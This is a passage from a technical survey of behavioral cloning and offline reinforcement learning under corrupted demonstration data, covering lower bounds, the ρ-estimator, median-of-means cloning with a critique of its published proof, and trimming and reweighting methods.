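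The argument holds only if the action leaves no other trace in the recording. If opening the valve raised a pressure reading at the next step, a learner with a model of the apparatus could detect recordings in which the action and the reading disagree. Ordinary BC scores each state-action pair separately and would miss the contradiction, so the same edits would still work against it.

The same factor H appears in the older account of compounding errors, where a policy that errs on a share p of the expert's steps can lose reward of order RHp. Foster and colleagues point out that this bound is tight even in an environment with three states. Liu and colleagues allow any constant share of corrupted pairs below one half. This is compatible with the 0.5% limit because their basic guarantee concerns how close the learned action probabilities are to the expert's at a typical state, and it leaves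 a residual term of order ε in the squared distance. An error of 1% at a typical state is good for a single prediction, but it amounts to one expected mistake per 100-step trajectory.

In many tasks, one wrong action loses less reward than it does with the valve. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the valve, μ equals R. A driver who earns up to 1 per step for keeping to a lane may lose only 1 out of a possible 100 by swerving briefly. If one such step per trajectory is undecidable and the learner gets everything else right, it loses at most 1. The value of a pair-level guarantee therefore depends on how much of the reward can depend on a single action.

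### The factor of dimension in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning works from stored records too, but the records include rewards, and the learner looks for the best policy in the environment, which may differ from the behavior in the data. Here corruption can be far more damaging. Zhang and colleagues study environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action. A plain table with S states and A actions is the special case d = SA. They prove that an adversary who can replace a share ε of the records can force a loss of order

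dHε

on any algorithm, with probability at least 1/4, even if the learner decides in advance which state-action pairs to sample.

In their construction, the agent walks down a tree of states to a leaf, then stays there and repeats one action for the rest of the episode. In an example with 20 states and 5 actions, d = 100, and ε is 0.1%. In the first environment, only one known leaf action gives a reward, which is 1 with probability 0.05 at each step. In the second environment, the state-action pair with the fewest records also gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.1. That pair accounts for at most 1% of the records, and about a tenth of its records show a reward, so those rewarded records make up at most about 0.1% of the dataset. The adversary can therefore erase all of those rewards, which makes data from the second environment look like data from the first.

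A learner that sees no rewards there loses 0.05 per step in the second environment if it goes to the known leaf, and 0.05 per step in the first if it goes to the other pair. If it chooses each half the time, it loses 0.025 per step in both environments, or about dHε/4 over nearly H steps. Once d reaches 1/ε, the bound is as large as the reward itself.

This contrasts with many problems in robust statistics, such as estimating a mean, where the damage from corruption need not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to solve SA separate estimation problems from one pool of data, which lets the adversary concentrate all its corruption on one of them. The factor d does not seem to be an artifact of their proof. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm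 whose loss from corruption in linear environments is of order ζd/n, where ζ is the total amount of corruption over n episodes, which they say matches the lower bound. The algorithm needs to know ζ, and the data must cover the best policy. Their adversary acts during data collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume edits to a finished dataset.

### Why cloning can avoid that factor

Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether imitation learning can avoid the growth with dimension. A simple counting argument suggests that it can when there is a separate decision for each state.

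Suppose the expert is deterministic and each state has enough records for a majority vote. To produce a tie in a state with c clean records, the adversary must either overwrite at least c/2 of them or add at least c false ones. An adversary who can corrupt εN records can therefore produce ties only in states whose clean records total at most 2εN. This makes at most a fraction 2ε of the expert's steps undecidable, regardless of the number of states.

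An adversary can spoil a rare state by corrupting only a few records, but the expert is rarely in that state, and the two effects cancel. With 100 equally common states and ε = 1%, the adversary can spoil two states, which account for 2% of the expert's steps. In offline reinforcement learning, the best policy might spend the whole episode in one of those two states, and the outcome would then depend entirely on 2% of the records. Cloning aims only to match the expert, so a state the expert seldom visits cannot affect the result that much.

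The factor H remains because the 2% of steps may be spread over many trajectories, with one decisive step in each. The argument also assumes that the learner faces the same situations as the expert. If emergencies make up 0.1% of the demonstrations but 10% of the trips after deployment, an adversary who corrupts 0.05% of the pairs, all from emergencies, makes the correct action undecidable in 10% of trips.

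A majority vote requires repeated visits to the same state. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a driving policy has to generalize from one state to another, and a bad record of one state can affect the policy in every state. The relevant theory is then about how well a learner can do when none of its candidate policies fits the data.

### Corruption as misfit

Rohatgi and colleagues study imitation when the set of candidates is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the source of the data. They want a learned policy whose squared Hellinger distance D² from the data source, with enough trajectories, is at most C times the best candidate's. Ideally, the approximation factor C would be 1.

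Contaminated trajectories can fit this description. Suppose a share 1 − ε of the trips come from an expert in Π and the rest come from a bad driver in the same car on the same roads. The squared Hellinger distance between the mixture and the expert is at most 2 − 2√(1 − ε), a bound of about 0.103 at ε = 0.1. The expert's policy is then a candidate with misfit of roughly ε, so a method with factor C gets within a distance of order Cε.

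The reduction has three requirements. First, the bad trajectories must obey the dynamics of the environment. A bad driver's trips meet this requirement, but a log fails it if someone has changed "brake" to "accelerate" and the next frame still shows the car at rest. Second, the policy behind the data must be allowed to depend on history. If the expert always turns left and the bad driver always turns right, the first turn reveals who is driving and therefore what every later turn will be. No single policy that looks only at the current state behaves this way, but the theory still applies if the state includes the history. The candidates in Π can still depend only on the current state. Third, the trajectories must be independent draws, which rules out an adversary who inspects the whole dataset before replacing some of it.

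BC handles such a mixture badly. Suppose H is 100 and 5% of trajectories come from the driver who always turns right. Policy A turns left with probability 99.9% at each step, and policy B with probability 90%. Their log-losses per step are 0.001 and 0.105 on the expert's data, and 6.9 and 2.3 on the bad driver's. Averaged over all the data, A has a loss of 0.35 and B has a loss of 0.22, so BC selects B. But A would match the expert on an entire trajectory 90% of the time, while B would do so about three times in 100,000.

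For BC with the log-loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most of order H log W/δ, where δ is the permitted failure probability and W bounds the ratio of an action's probability under the data source to its probability under any candidate. If every candidate gives every action a probability of at least 0.1%, W can be 1,000, and H log W is about 690 at H = 100. Because D² never exceeds 2, the guarantee is then empty once ε exceeds about 0.3%, even without the factor 1/δ and other constants. If some candidates give probability zero to actions that occur in the data, there may be no finite C.

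The dependence on δ is easy to remedy. For δ = 0.05, the learner can split the data into eight parts, train BC separately on four of them, and use the other four to choose among the resulting policies, although the factor H remains.

### The ρ-estimator and its cost

A constant C, independent of H, is possible in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain it by adapting the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed with colleagues. To compare two policies π and π′ on one trajectory, it takes the ratio x of the probabilities they give to all the recorded actions together, and computes

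τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1).

This score stays between −1 and 1 and is 0 if both policies give the trajectory the same probability. If π′ makes the trajectory 100 times as probable as π does, the score is 0.82, and at a million times it is 0.998. The two policies' log-losses would differ by 4.6 in the first case and 13.8 in the second. The estimator adds up the scores over all trajectories and picks the policy π whose highest total against any π′ is smallest.

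In the example of the two drivers, the careful policy makes each of the expert's trajectories about 34,000 times as probable as the vague policy does. The vague policy makes each of the bad driver's trajectories 10²⁰⁰ times as probable as the careful one does. Under the log-loss, the second ratio outweighs the first. Under τ, both ratios give a score near the limit, so each trajectory counts as roughly one vote, and the careful policy wins by about 95 to 5.

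Since x contains only ratios of action probabilities, the environment's transition probabilities cancel, so the learner does not need to know them. This removes the obstacle to using the Scheffé tournament for imitation. But the ρ-estimator controls the Hellinger distance, and Chen and colleagues warn that under contamination, guarantees of this kind can give an error of order √ε instead of ε. For a stochastic expert, a squared distance of order ε gives a lost reward of order R√ε, and √ε is ten times ε when ε = 1%. For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is at most 4R · D², which is of order Rε, and no method can improve on this except in the constant. The dimension affects the bound only through log|Π|/n, which goes to zero as the number of trajectories grows. For trajectory-level contamination that meets the three requirements, this supports a positive answer to the open question about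 dimension.

The theorem does not cover edited logs, which can contain impossible trajectories. Each trajectory's score lies between −1 and 1, so a small share of impossible trajectories cannot change the average score by much. A similar guarantee therefore probably holds for edited logs, but it would need its own proof.

The difficulty is computation. With K candidate policies, the estimator makes on the order of K² comparisons on every trajectory, which is easy for four policies but infeasible for a million. For neural networks, it requires minimizing an objective over one policy while maximizing it over another, and that objective contains a product of H ratios.

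Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses, as BC does, has a factor of at least order H in some problems, even if it uses a different loss at each step. They acknowledge a large caveat, which is that the best candidate's squared distance from the data source in their construction is only 2^(−H), or about 10^(−30) at H = 100, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The result rules out a general guarantee with constant C for these methods, but it does not show that every per-step loss fails when 1% of the trajectories are bad. For the log-loss, they give separate examples in which the factor H appears at ordinary levels of misfit.

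Other efficient algorithms also face limits. BC is easy to compute for a simple class of sequence models with fixed features and linear scores. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this class achieves a constant C, or even one that grows somewhat more slowly than every power of H. This result does not rule out a factor such as √H. When there are two possible actions, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that lowers the factor to about H/k for any constant k, but it requires more computation. These results concern misfit in general, and mostly clean data might be easier.

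### Why most of the data must be clean

As ε rises toward one half, ε/(1 − ε) rises toward 1, the maximum total variation. At ε = 0.3, two experts can differ by 43% in total variation and still produce the same data, and the unavoidable loss is 21% of R. At ε = 0.4, these figures are 67% and 33%. At one half, any two experts are indistinguishable, because the adversary can supply demonstrations from a rival expert. Clean demonstrations must also be the majority at each decision that matters, as the valve example showed.

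A learner can do without a clean majority only if it can rule out the rival some other way. It may know that the errors are uniform, it may be able to question the expert, or Π may exclude the rival. Without such help, the learner can still narrow the choice. The expert produced a fraction 1 − ε of the data, so a candidate qualifies only if it can account for at least that much. If no two candidates ever produce the same trajectory, at most 1/(1 − ε) of them qualify, which means at most two when 60% of the data is bad and at most four when 75% is. A single demonstration known to be clean is then enough to identify the right one.

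## Behavioral cloning with a median-of-means loss

The ρ-estimator resists bad trajectories but requires far too much computation for neural networks. Liu and colleagues propose Robust Behavior Cloning (RBC), which requires less computation and works on individual state-action pairs. It keeps the log-loss of ordinary BC but replaces the average over the dataset with a median over small batches. In their experiments, RBC learns almost as well from corrupted data as BC does from clean data. However, the proof of its guarantee contains an error, and the guarantee needs an extra term.

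### The objective

RBC starts from N pairs, of which an adversary may have replaced a share ε after inspecting all of them. The learner shuffles the pairs and deals them into M batches of equal size b, where

b ≤ 1/(3ε).

Let ℓⱼ(π) be the average log-loss of policy π on batch j. RBC picks

π̂ = the policy π in Π that minimizes max over π′ in Π of median over j of (ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)).

The median compares π with a competitor π′. If the median is positive, π′ fits better than π on at least half of the batches. The maximum is the margin by which the best competitor beats π, and RBC chooses the policy with the smallest margin. The margin is never negative, because π can be its own competitor, which gives a difference of zero.

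With ordinary averages, introducing a competitor would change nothing, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages and the policy with the lowest average loss wins every comparison. With medians, the two quantities can differ. Suppose the expert's policy has losses of 1, 4 and 7 on three batches, and a competitor has losses of 1.5, 3.9 and 7.5. The competitor has the lower median loss, 3.9 against 4, although it fits worse on two of the three batches. Subtracting the expert's loss from the competitor's on each batch gives 0.5, −0.1 and 0.5, and the median of 0.5 correctly favors the expert.

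Taking the difference between two policies' losses on each batch also reduces noise. A policy's loss varies from batch to batch largely because some batches contain harder states, and both policies face the same states. More of this variation cancels when the policies are similar, which helps most when their losses are close.

In *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2016) warn that directly minimizing the median-of-means loss is hard to analyze because the median is not linear. They instead compare pairs of candidates in a tournament. Lecué and Lerasle add that direct minimization cannot reach the best possible rates of convergence. They consider the tournament impossible to compute and replace it with the min-max form that RBC uses. Liu and colleagues say that direct minimization can also work in practice and that they chose the min-max form for theoretical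 reasons.

### How small the batches become

Each replaced pair can spoil at most one batch, and the limit on b ensures at least 3εN batches, so at most a third of them contain a bad pair. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 0.10, b is 3, which gives 20,000 batches. The 6,000 bad pairs can spoil at most 6,000 of these. The expected number is about 5,400, because the learner shuffles the pairs after the adversary has acted and some bad pairs land in the same batch.

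At ε = 0.20, 1/(3ε) is 1.67, so b has to be 1. Each batch is then a single record, and the method takes the median of individual losses. The limit is somewhat cautious, since batches of two would still leave at least 60% of the batches clean. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) faces the same trade-off when it uses median-of-means for comparison. It limits corruption to 4% and uses blocks of ten, so that about two thirds of the blocks stay clean.

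Small batches can hide a policy's errors in rare situations, even when the data is uncorrupted. Suppose red lights make up 15% of the records, and two policies agree everywhere except that one brakes at red lights and the other accelerates. With b = 3, 61% of the batches (0.85³) contain no red light. The two losses are identical on those batches, so the median difference is zero, however large the second policy's loss is on the other 39%. The two policies are therefore tied under RBC, and more data does not help.

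In general, the median ignores any group of states that appears in fewer than half of the batches. This happens when the group's share of the records is below 1 − 2^(−1/b), the threshold given in the last column of the table.

| ε of pairs | Largest b | Batches from 60,000 pairs | Most batches an adversary can spoil | Share of records the median can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | about 1,800 | 600 | 2.1% |
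| 5% | 6 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10.9% |
| 10% | 3 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 20.6% |
| 15% | 2 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 29.3% |
| 20% | 1 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 50% |

Above ε = 1/3 no batch size satisfies the limit, although the definition of the adversary allows any ε below one half.

For small ε the ignored share is about 2.1ε. This is close to the minimum possible in the worst case, because an adversary can make up to 2ε of a deterministic expert's steps undecidable for any learner. But RBC can ignore this share even when the data is clean.

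### What the two theorems claim

The theorems assume that Π is finite and contains the expert's policy π\*. Let τ be the value of the min-max objective at the policy RBC returns. The first theorem of Liu and colleagues states that, with high probability,

average over the expert's states of TV(π̂, π\*)² ≤ C · (log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ),

where TV compares the two policies' action probabilities in one state, δ controls the failure probability and C is a constant. The second theorem converts this into lost reward. It gives each step a reward between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so that 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. Then

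lost reward ≤ C/(1 − γ)² · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ).

The first term under the square root matches the error of ordinary BC on clean data, so the abstract describes the guarantee as nearly the same as that of BC on expert demonstrations. However, the error does not vanish as N grows, because of τ. Liu and colleagues explain that τ contains a part of order 1/b, which they equate with order ε, and a part that comes from imperfect optimization. Since ε limits b, ten times as much data gives ten times as many batches of the same size. The median then approaches the typical result for a batch of three, which can differ from the average over all records.

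Some dependence on ε is unavoidable for any method, but the second theorem's bound, of order √ε/(1 − γ)², is large even when ε is small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, it is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, while the largest possible total reward is 100. The bound is informative only when ε is below about (1 − γ)², or 0.01%. For deterministic policies the square root is unnecessary, because the total variation in each state is either 0 or 1 and its average square is therefore the error rate. The older analysis of compounding errors then gives a loss of order ε/(1 − γ)². This is informative for ε below about 1%, consistent with the limit of order 1/H on pair-level corruption.

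Liu and colleagues say that no offline method can avoid the quadratic factor without knowledge of the environment. Foster and colleagues later avoided it for clean data by analyzing whole trajectories, but their argument does not apply to RBC because RBC shuffles individual pairs.

The red-light example shows a more serious problem with the first theorem. The objective there is zero for both policies, so RBC may return the one that accelerates, with τ = 0. The theorem then implies that this policy's squared distance from the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But the policy is completely wrong in 15% of the expert's states, so the average squared distance is 0.15 for any amount of data.

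RBC can even prefer the wrong policy. Suppose a task has a single state, in which the expert turns left 80% of the time, and Π also contains a policy that turns left 99% of the time. About 51% (0.8³) of batches of three consist only of left turns, and on those the second policy has the lower loss. With 20,000 clean batches, RBC prefers the second policy more than 99.9% of the time, and τ is again zero. For the theorem to hold, τ needs an added term of order 1/b, which its computed value may not include.

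This matters in practice because Liu and colleagues suggest using the objective's final value to certify that a policy is accurate. In both examples, the policy is wrong even though the value is the best possible. The search may also miss the best competitor, which would make the computed value too low.

### Two steps of the proof

The proof starts from a quantity that measures how far the learned policy is from the expert's. For a recorded action a in state s, let

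W = √(π̂(a|s)/π\*(a|s)).

Let E[W] be the average of W over the expert's states and actions. When the policies agree, E[W] is 1, so −log E[W] is 0. Otherwise −log E[W] is positive, and twice its value is at least the average squared total variation between the policies. For a clean batch fixed in advance, a known lemma bounds the sum of the −log E[W] terms over the batch by the observed loss difference plus log(|Π|/δ).

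One batch contains only b records, so this argument produces an error of order log(|Π|/δ)/b instead of log(|Π|/δ)/N. To reach N, the proof multiplies the batch's loss difference by M = N/b, as if b records carried the weight of the whole dataset. It then has to evaluate −log E[W^M], and it moves the exponent outside the average:

−log E[W^M] = −M log E[W].

These are not equal. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a power is at least the power of the average, so

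−log E[W^M] ≤ −M log E[W].

The proof needs the inequality in the opposite direction. Suppose the expert chooses between two actions with equal probability and the learned policy chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. With M = 20,000 batches, −M log E[W] is about 102, but −log E[W^M] is about −1,820. If both policies allow the same actions, −log E[W^M] is zero at M = 2 and never positive for larger M, so it cannot serve as a bound on a distance.

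Without the multiplication, the argument gives an average squared distance of at most

2 log(|Π|/δ)/b + τ

for a clean batch fixed in advance. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and b = 3, the first term is about 11, while a squared total variation never exceeds 1. Even at b = 33 the term is slightly above 1, so the bound says nothing at a corruption rate of 1%.

The other doubtful step is from clean batches to the median batch. An adversary can plant records with unremarkable losses, so the median batch may be corrupted. Even if it is clean, it is not fixed in advance, because which batch is the median depends on the data and the learned policy.

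This gap looks repairable. At least half of the batches have a loss difference no larger than the median, and at most a third are corrupted. So at least a sixth of all batches are clean and have such a difference, and any of them can replace the median batch in the proof. Replacing log(1/δ) with log(M/δ) covers every batch at once and adds about 20 to the numerator for 20,000 batches. No similar repair can fix the step with the exponent, because the red-light example contradicts the conclusion itself.

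### What Lecué and Lerasle's theorem supports

The general theory of median-of-means gives a firmer result, but under narrower conditions. Lecué and Lerasle study regression with squared error. The outliers can be arbitrary in both inputs and outputs, while the remaining records must be independent. The set of candidate functions must be convex, meaning that the average of two candidates is also a candidate. Under further conditions on the noise and on the number of blocks, the squared error of the learned function is, up to constants, at most the larger of

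the best rate on clean data, and (number of outliers)/N.

The second quantity is the floor of order ε that the theorem for RBC does not state separately. It does not shrink as N grows if the share of outliers stays fixed.

The theorem also requires blocks large enough to include rare inputs, a condition missing from RBC. Each block must have at least 96θ₀² records, where θ₀ compares the root-mean-square difference between a candidate and the best function with their mean absolute difference. θ₀ is at least 1 and becomes large if candidates can differ sharply from the best function on rare inputs. If two functions differ by a constant on a share p of the inputs and agree elsewhere, the ratio of the two differences is 1/√p, so each block needs at least 96/p records. A block of that minimum size contains about 96 of the rare inputs on average, so these inputs affect nearly every block's mean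 loss and therefore the median.

With large blocks, the theorem allows few outliers, at most N/(768θ₀²). That is 78 out of 60,000 records even if θ₀ is 1, and 11 if policies may differ on only 15% of the inputs. The experiments with RBC have up to 12,000 outliers. The theorem's stated confidence is also positive only with more than about 1,800 blocks, which requires at least 175,000 records. Such constants usually come from convenient steps in a proof, and the method may well work far beyond them. But the theorem does not justify batches of three, let alone batches of one.

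The theorem also does not closely fit imitation with neural networks. The average of two networks is generally not a network of the same size, so the candidate set is not convex. Consecutive pairs in a trajectory are not independent, and the theorem does not cover the log-loss. It supports an error proportional to the share of outliers in well-behaved regression problems, which makes a similar result for policies plausible but does not prove one.

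### The algorithm that actually runs

Nobody can search through every competitor when the policies are neural networks, so Liu and colleagues approximate the objective with two networks, π and π′, that start from different random weights. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the data and deal them into new batches.
2. Compute ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) on every batch and find the batch with the median difference.
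3. On that batch, take a gradient step that lowers the objective for π and one that raises it for π′.

Updating the competitor π′ to raise ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) means lowering its own loss, ℓⱼ(π′). Both networks therefore take an ordinary BC step on the same batch, and π′ affects π only by influencing which batch is chosen.

Lecué and Lerasle use nearly the same procedure for linear regression, except that they find the median block again between the two steps. They recommend new blocks at every step because fixed blocks can trap the search at a poor solution. One can also count how often each record belongs to the median block and suspect the records that rarely do. *DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) applies median-of-means to training deep networks outside imitation learning, to handle everyday problems such as measurement errors and unreliable sources.

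A short calculation suggests why the heuristic avoids many outliers. With squared error, let f and f′ be the two networks' predictions for a recorded action a. The loss difference is

(f − a)² − (f′ − a)² = (f − f′)(f + f′ − 2a).

Once both networks fit the clean data, the second factor is close to zero for a clean record and large for an outlier. For example, if the predictions are 0.30 and 0.32, a recorded action of 0.31 gives a difference of zero, an action of −1 gives −0.052 and an action of +1 gives +0.028. Outliers therefore fall at both ends of the ranking, with the clean records in the middle. An adversary could avoid the ends by planting actions close to the predictions, or by repeating one false action so consistently in some states that both networks learn it.

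To speed up these runs, Liu and colleagues used several batches around the median instead of only the median batch. They do not report how many, and their list of settings does not include b. If each batch holds one record, this means training on records from the middle of the ranking, which is closer to trimming both ends than to taking a median of means.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RBC on the Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant robots in the PyBullet physics simulator. The experts were agents trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The researchers picked a share ε of the state-action pairs at random and overwrote only the actions, which range from −1 to 1. In one version the false actions were −1 or +1, and in the other they were uniformly random.

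With 60,000 pairs, RBC's reward stayed close to the expert's on all four tasks as ε rose from 0 to 20%, while ordinary BC's reward collapsed. In another experiment, with ε at 15% and datasets of 5,000 to 80,000 pairs, RBC earned nearly the same reward as BC trained on an equally large clean dataset, while ordinary BC did not improve as the corrupted dataset grew. RBC also did better than a method that repeatedly reweights the records. The rewards are averages over 20 trials in the simulator, which show how much a trained policy's reward varies from run to run, but apparently not how much the outcome would change if the training were repeated.

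RBC is slower because it has to compute the loss on every record to find the median batch. The table gives the time each method took to reach 95% of the expert's reward, with RBC learning from corrupted data and BC from clean data.

| Task | RBC | BC on clean data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 368 s | 88 s | 4.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 597 s | 174 s | 3.4 |
| Ant | 134 s | 49 s | 2.7 |
| Walker2D | 385 s | 159 s | 2.4 |

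Liu and colleagues call these times comparable. A factor of two to four is noticeable, but it would rarely rule the method out.

The comparison with ordinary BC is less demanding than it looks. All the models were trained with squared error, which corresponds to the log-loss of a Gaussian with fixed variance and makes BC predict the mean action. If −1 and +1 are equally likely, the false actions average to zero, as do the uniform ones. With unlimited data from a deterministic expert, ordinary BC would therefore learn the expert's action multiplied by 1 − ε. At ε = 20%, each learned action would be 80% of the expert's, and anyone who knew the form of the noise could correct it by dividing by 0.8.

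Minimizing absolute error would be another simple remedy. The model would then predict the median action, which here is still the expert's because 80% of the records agree. Lecué and Lerasle trace this method back to Laplace. It would not withstand grossly wrong inputs, but the experiments with RBC changed only the outputs, so it would have been a natural baseline.

*ABC* (2022), a study of adversarial behavioral cloning, shows the same weakness of the mean on another version of Hopper. The training data combined 200 expert trajectories with 100 from a random policy. The random actions shift the mean action where the two policies differ, but they leave the most common action unchanged. BC earned almost no reward, while a method that targets the most common action performed well.

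The false actions had random signs, so their effects partly canceled. False actions that all pointed the same way would have shifted the mean further, although Liu and colleagues say they chose theirs to have the maximum effect and to be hard to detect. The false actions were also spread evenly over the data and did not take the defense into account. An adversary who knew about RBC could replace most of the actions in a rare phase of movement, such as recovery from a stumble, with one plausible wrong action. The experiments therefore show resistance to random errors in recorded actions but do not test the worst case in the definition.

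At ε = 20% the limit on b allows only batches of one, where the theoretical guarantee is weakest, yet RBC did well. One likely reason is that a neural network shares its weights across states, so it can learn about a state from records of similar ones. *OrderGrad* (2026) reports a similar success in a much simpler setting, fitting a straight line to data with a coherent set of false labels. Training on the median of the individual rewards, each a negative squared error, gave the lowest error on clean data, 0.064. The noise in the clean labels has a variance of 0.0625, so the fit was close to perfect. But a line has only two parameters, and every record helps to determine both. The remaining records are much less useful for learning a policy for rare situations.

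Ordinary BC also reached the expert's level on these tasks with very little clean data, so Liu and colleagues infer that compounding errors matter little there. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method performs on long tasks in which one wrong action can lose most of the reward.

### Replications and later guarantees

Liu and colleagues describe their result as the first theoretical guarantee for offline imitation with a constant share of arbitrary outliers. Tangkaratt and colleagues published a theory of robust imitation a year earlier, but it concerns noisy demonstrators, and their method interacts with the environment. Liu and colleagues may have been the first to pose the offline question, but their published proof does not establish the guarantee.

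Later theory still does not seem to provide a guarantee for RBC that has an explicit term of order ε and holds for dependent data and neural policies. Sriraman and colleagues assume random noise and get their best results by querying the expert. The guarantee for the ρ-estimator does not cover an adversary who edits individual pairs after seeing them.

No independent replication of the experiments appears to have been published. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares several methods on noisy demonstrations, including ordinary BC, a weighted version and one with a recurrent network, but not RBC. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) also learns from corrupted datasets, but it gives the learner a small verified set for judging the other records.

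## Removing or down-weighting suspect demonstrations

Median-of-means cloning limits the influence of bad records without deciding which ones are bad. The methods in this section do decide. They give each record a weight wᵢ and minimize

Σ wᵢ · (−log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)).

Giving a demonstration a weight of 0 removes it from training, and a small weight leaves it with little influence. Some methods set the weights from the suspect data alone, which works only if good and bad demonstrations differ recognizably. Others compare the data with a small set of demonstrations known to be clean.

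### Dropping the records that fit worst

Neural networks tend to fit clean records sooner than bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, observed this in image classification with 40% of the labels wrong, whether the errors were random or systematic. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Compute the loss of every record under the current model and keep the share α with the lowest losses.
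2. Retrain the model on those records only.

Ideally, the learner would search all subsets of that size for the one a model can fit best. That search is intractable even for linear regression. Alternating between the two steps approximates it but can get stuck at a poor solution.

An imitation learner can trim individual state-action pairs or whole trajectories. When errors are scattered over 1% of the steps of long trajectories, trimming whole trajectories would discard most of the data, while trimming pairs needs to discard only a little over 1% of it.

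Shen and Sanghavi prove a guarantee for linear models. The outputs of the bad records, which here are the recorded actions, can be arbitrary, but the inputs must be correct. If the clean share is above a certain threshold and α is below the clean share, then with high probability each round satisfies

new error ≤ ½ · old error + c · σ + a term that vanishes with more data.

The error is the distance between the learned and the true parameters, σ is the size of the noise in the clean outputs, and c is a constant. Ten rounds reduce a large initial error by a factor of about a thousand, unless it first reaches a floor proportional to σ. More data does not lower this floor, but the floor is close to zero for a nearly deterministic expert. The theorem applies to a neural network only if training adjusts just the last layer.

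Because α must be below the clean share, trimming always removes some clean records. If 10% of the records are bad and the learner trims 15%, it discards clean records that make up at least 5% of all records, and these are the clean records with the highest losses.

The theorem also requires that every subset the algorithm might keep determines all the parameters. Suppose emergencies make up 2% of the records and one feature of the model is active only in emergencies. A subset without emergencies contains no information about that feature, so the condition fails. Trimming can produce such a subset. If the first model gives the correct emergency action a probability of 5%, the loss on those records is 3.0, and the learner may trim them all. A model retrained without them may give that action a probability of 0.1%, which raises the loss to 6.9 and keeps the records out in every later round.

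Another theorem covers data from several demonstrators who each follow a different linear rule. Trimming converges to one of these rules if the starting model is close enough to it and α is below that demonstrator's share of the data. If two demonstrators supply 60% and 40% of the data and α is 35%, trimming can therefore converge to either one's rule.

### Weighting records by their likelihood

A cutoff treats a record just above it very differently from one just below. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, use gradual weights instead. They first train a policy π_old by ordinary BC, then train a new one to maximize

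Σ π_old(aᵢ|sᵢ) · log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

The new policy becomes π_old for the next round. The method runs for five rounds, and each round trains five networks on separate parts of the data and averages them.

The weights limit the effect of a single outlier. An action with probability 0.001 has a log-loss of 6.9, but its weighted loss is 0.0069. With discrete actions, no record contributes more than 0.37 to the loss once the old and new policies agree. The first round is still ordinary BC, though, and each round's policy sets the weights for the next round.

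A single state shows what this feedback does. Let p(a|s) be the frequency of action a in the records of state s. If the policy is flexible enough to fit each state separately, then after k rounds

π_k(a|s) is proportional to p(a|s)^k.

Suppose 60% of the records show the correct action and 40% show one wrong action. After five rounds, the policy takes the correct action 88% of the time. But if the wrong action makes up 55% of the records, the policy takes it 73% of the time after five rounds, and further rounds push this toward 100%. The same feedback also distorts what the policy learns from clean data. If an expert turns left 80% of the time, the policy turns left 99.9% of the time, because the method looks for the single best action and does not reproduce the expert's variety.

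Sasaki and Yamashina assume that the demonstrator errs at each step with a small probability η that is the same in every state. With continuous actions, the expert's actions must also form the highest peak in the data, which a majority of clean data does not guarantee. Suppose 80% of the actions come from an expert whose actions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 20% cluster around a wrong action with a standard deviation of 0.1. The wrong peak has a density of 0.80 and the correct one 0.64, so a policy flexible enough to represent both peaks would drift toward the wrong one. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge this limitation, and in their experiments the method did worse when the errors were always the same action. They give no guarantee against arbitrary corruption.

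In tests on simulated robots, scores were scaled so that 1 is the expert and 0 is a random policy. With 50,000 noisy pairs, ordinary BC averaged 0.20 over four tasks, an average of five BC networks reached 0.44, and the full method reached 0.75. Averaging networks therefore accounts for a good part of the gain. The full method's scores varied by task, from 0.36 on Walker2D to 1.06 on HalfCheetah.

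Another experiment pooled data with noise rates from 5% to 100%, so random choices made up more than half of the actions. The method still matched the expert on all three tasks, because the random actions were spread over the whole range and the expert's actions still formed a peak.

Other researchers report that the method sometimes collapses when many demonstrations are poor (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*). On Walker2D with mildly noisy actions, it earned a reward of 192, against 815 for ordinary BC on the same data. With human demonstrations of a robot arm, it succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 76% for ordinary BC.

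### Removing demonstrations that contradict the rest

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) also weights whole demonstrations, based on how well they agree with one another. It measures agreement using entropy, which is how unpredictable the policy's actions are. Each demonstration gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must sum to M, the number of demonstrations the user is prepared to trust. For any given weights, the method takes the highest-entropy policy among those that match the weighted demonstrations on a list of chosen features. It then looks for the weights that minimize this entropy. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the combined behavior less predictable, so it should receive a low weight.

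M has to be large enough. Suppose four demonstrations always turn left and two always turn right. With M = 4, only the four left turns give zero entropy. With M = 2, the two right turns also give zero entropy, so minimizing entropy doesn't favor the majority. With M = 4, the method would remove the right turns even if they were a legitimate alternative.

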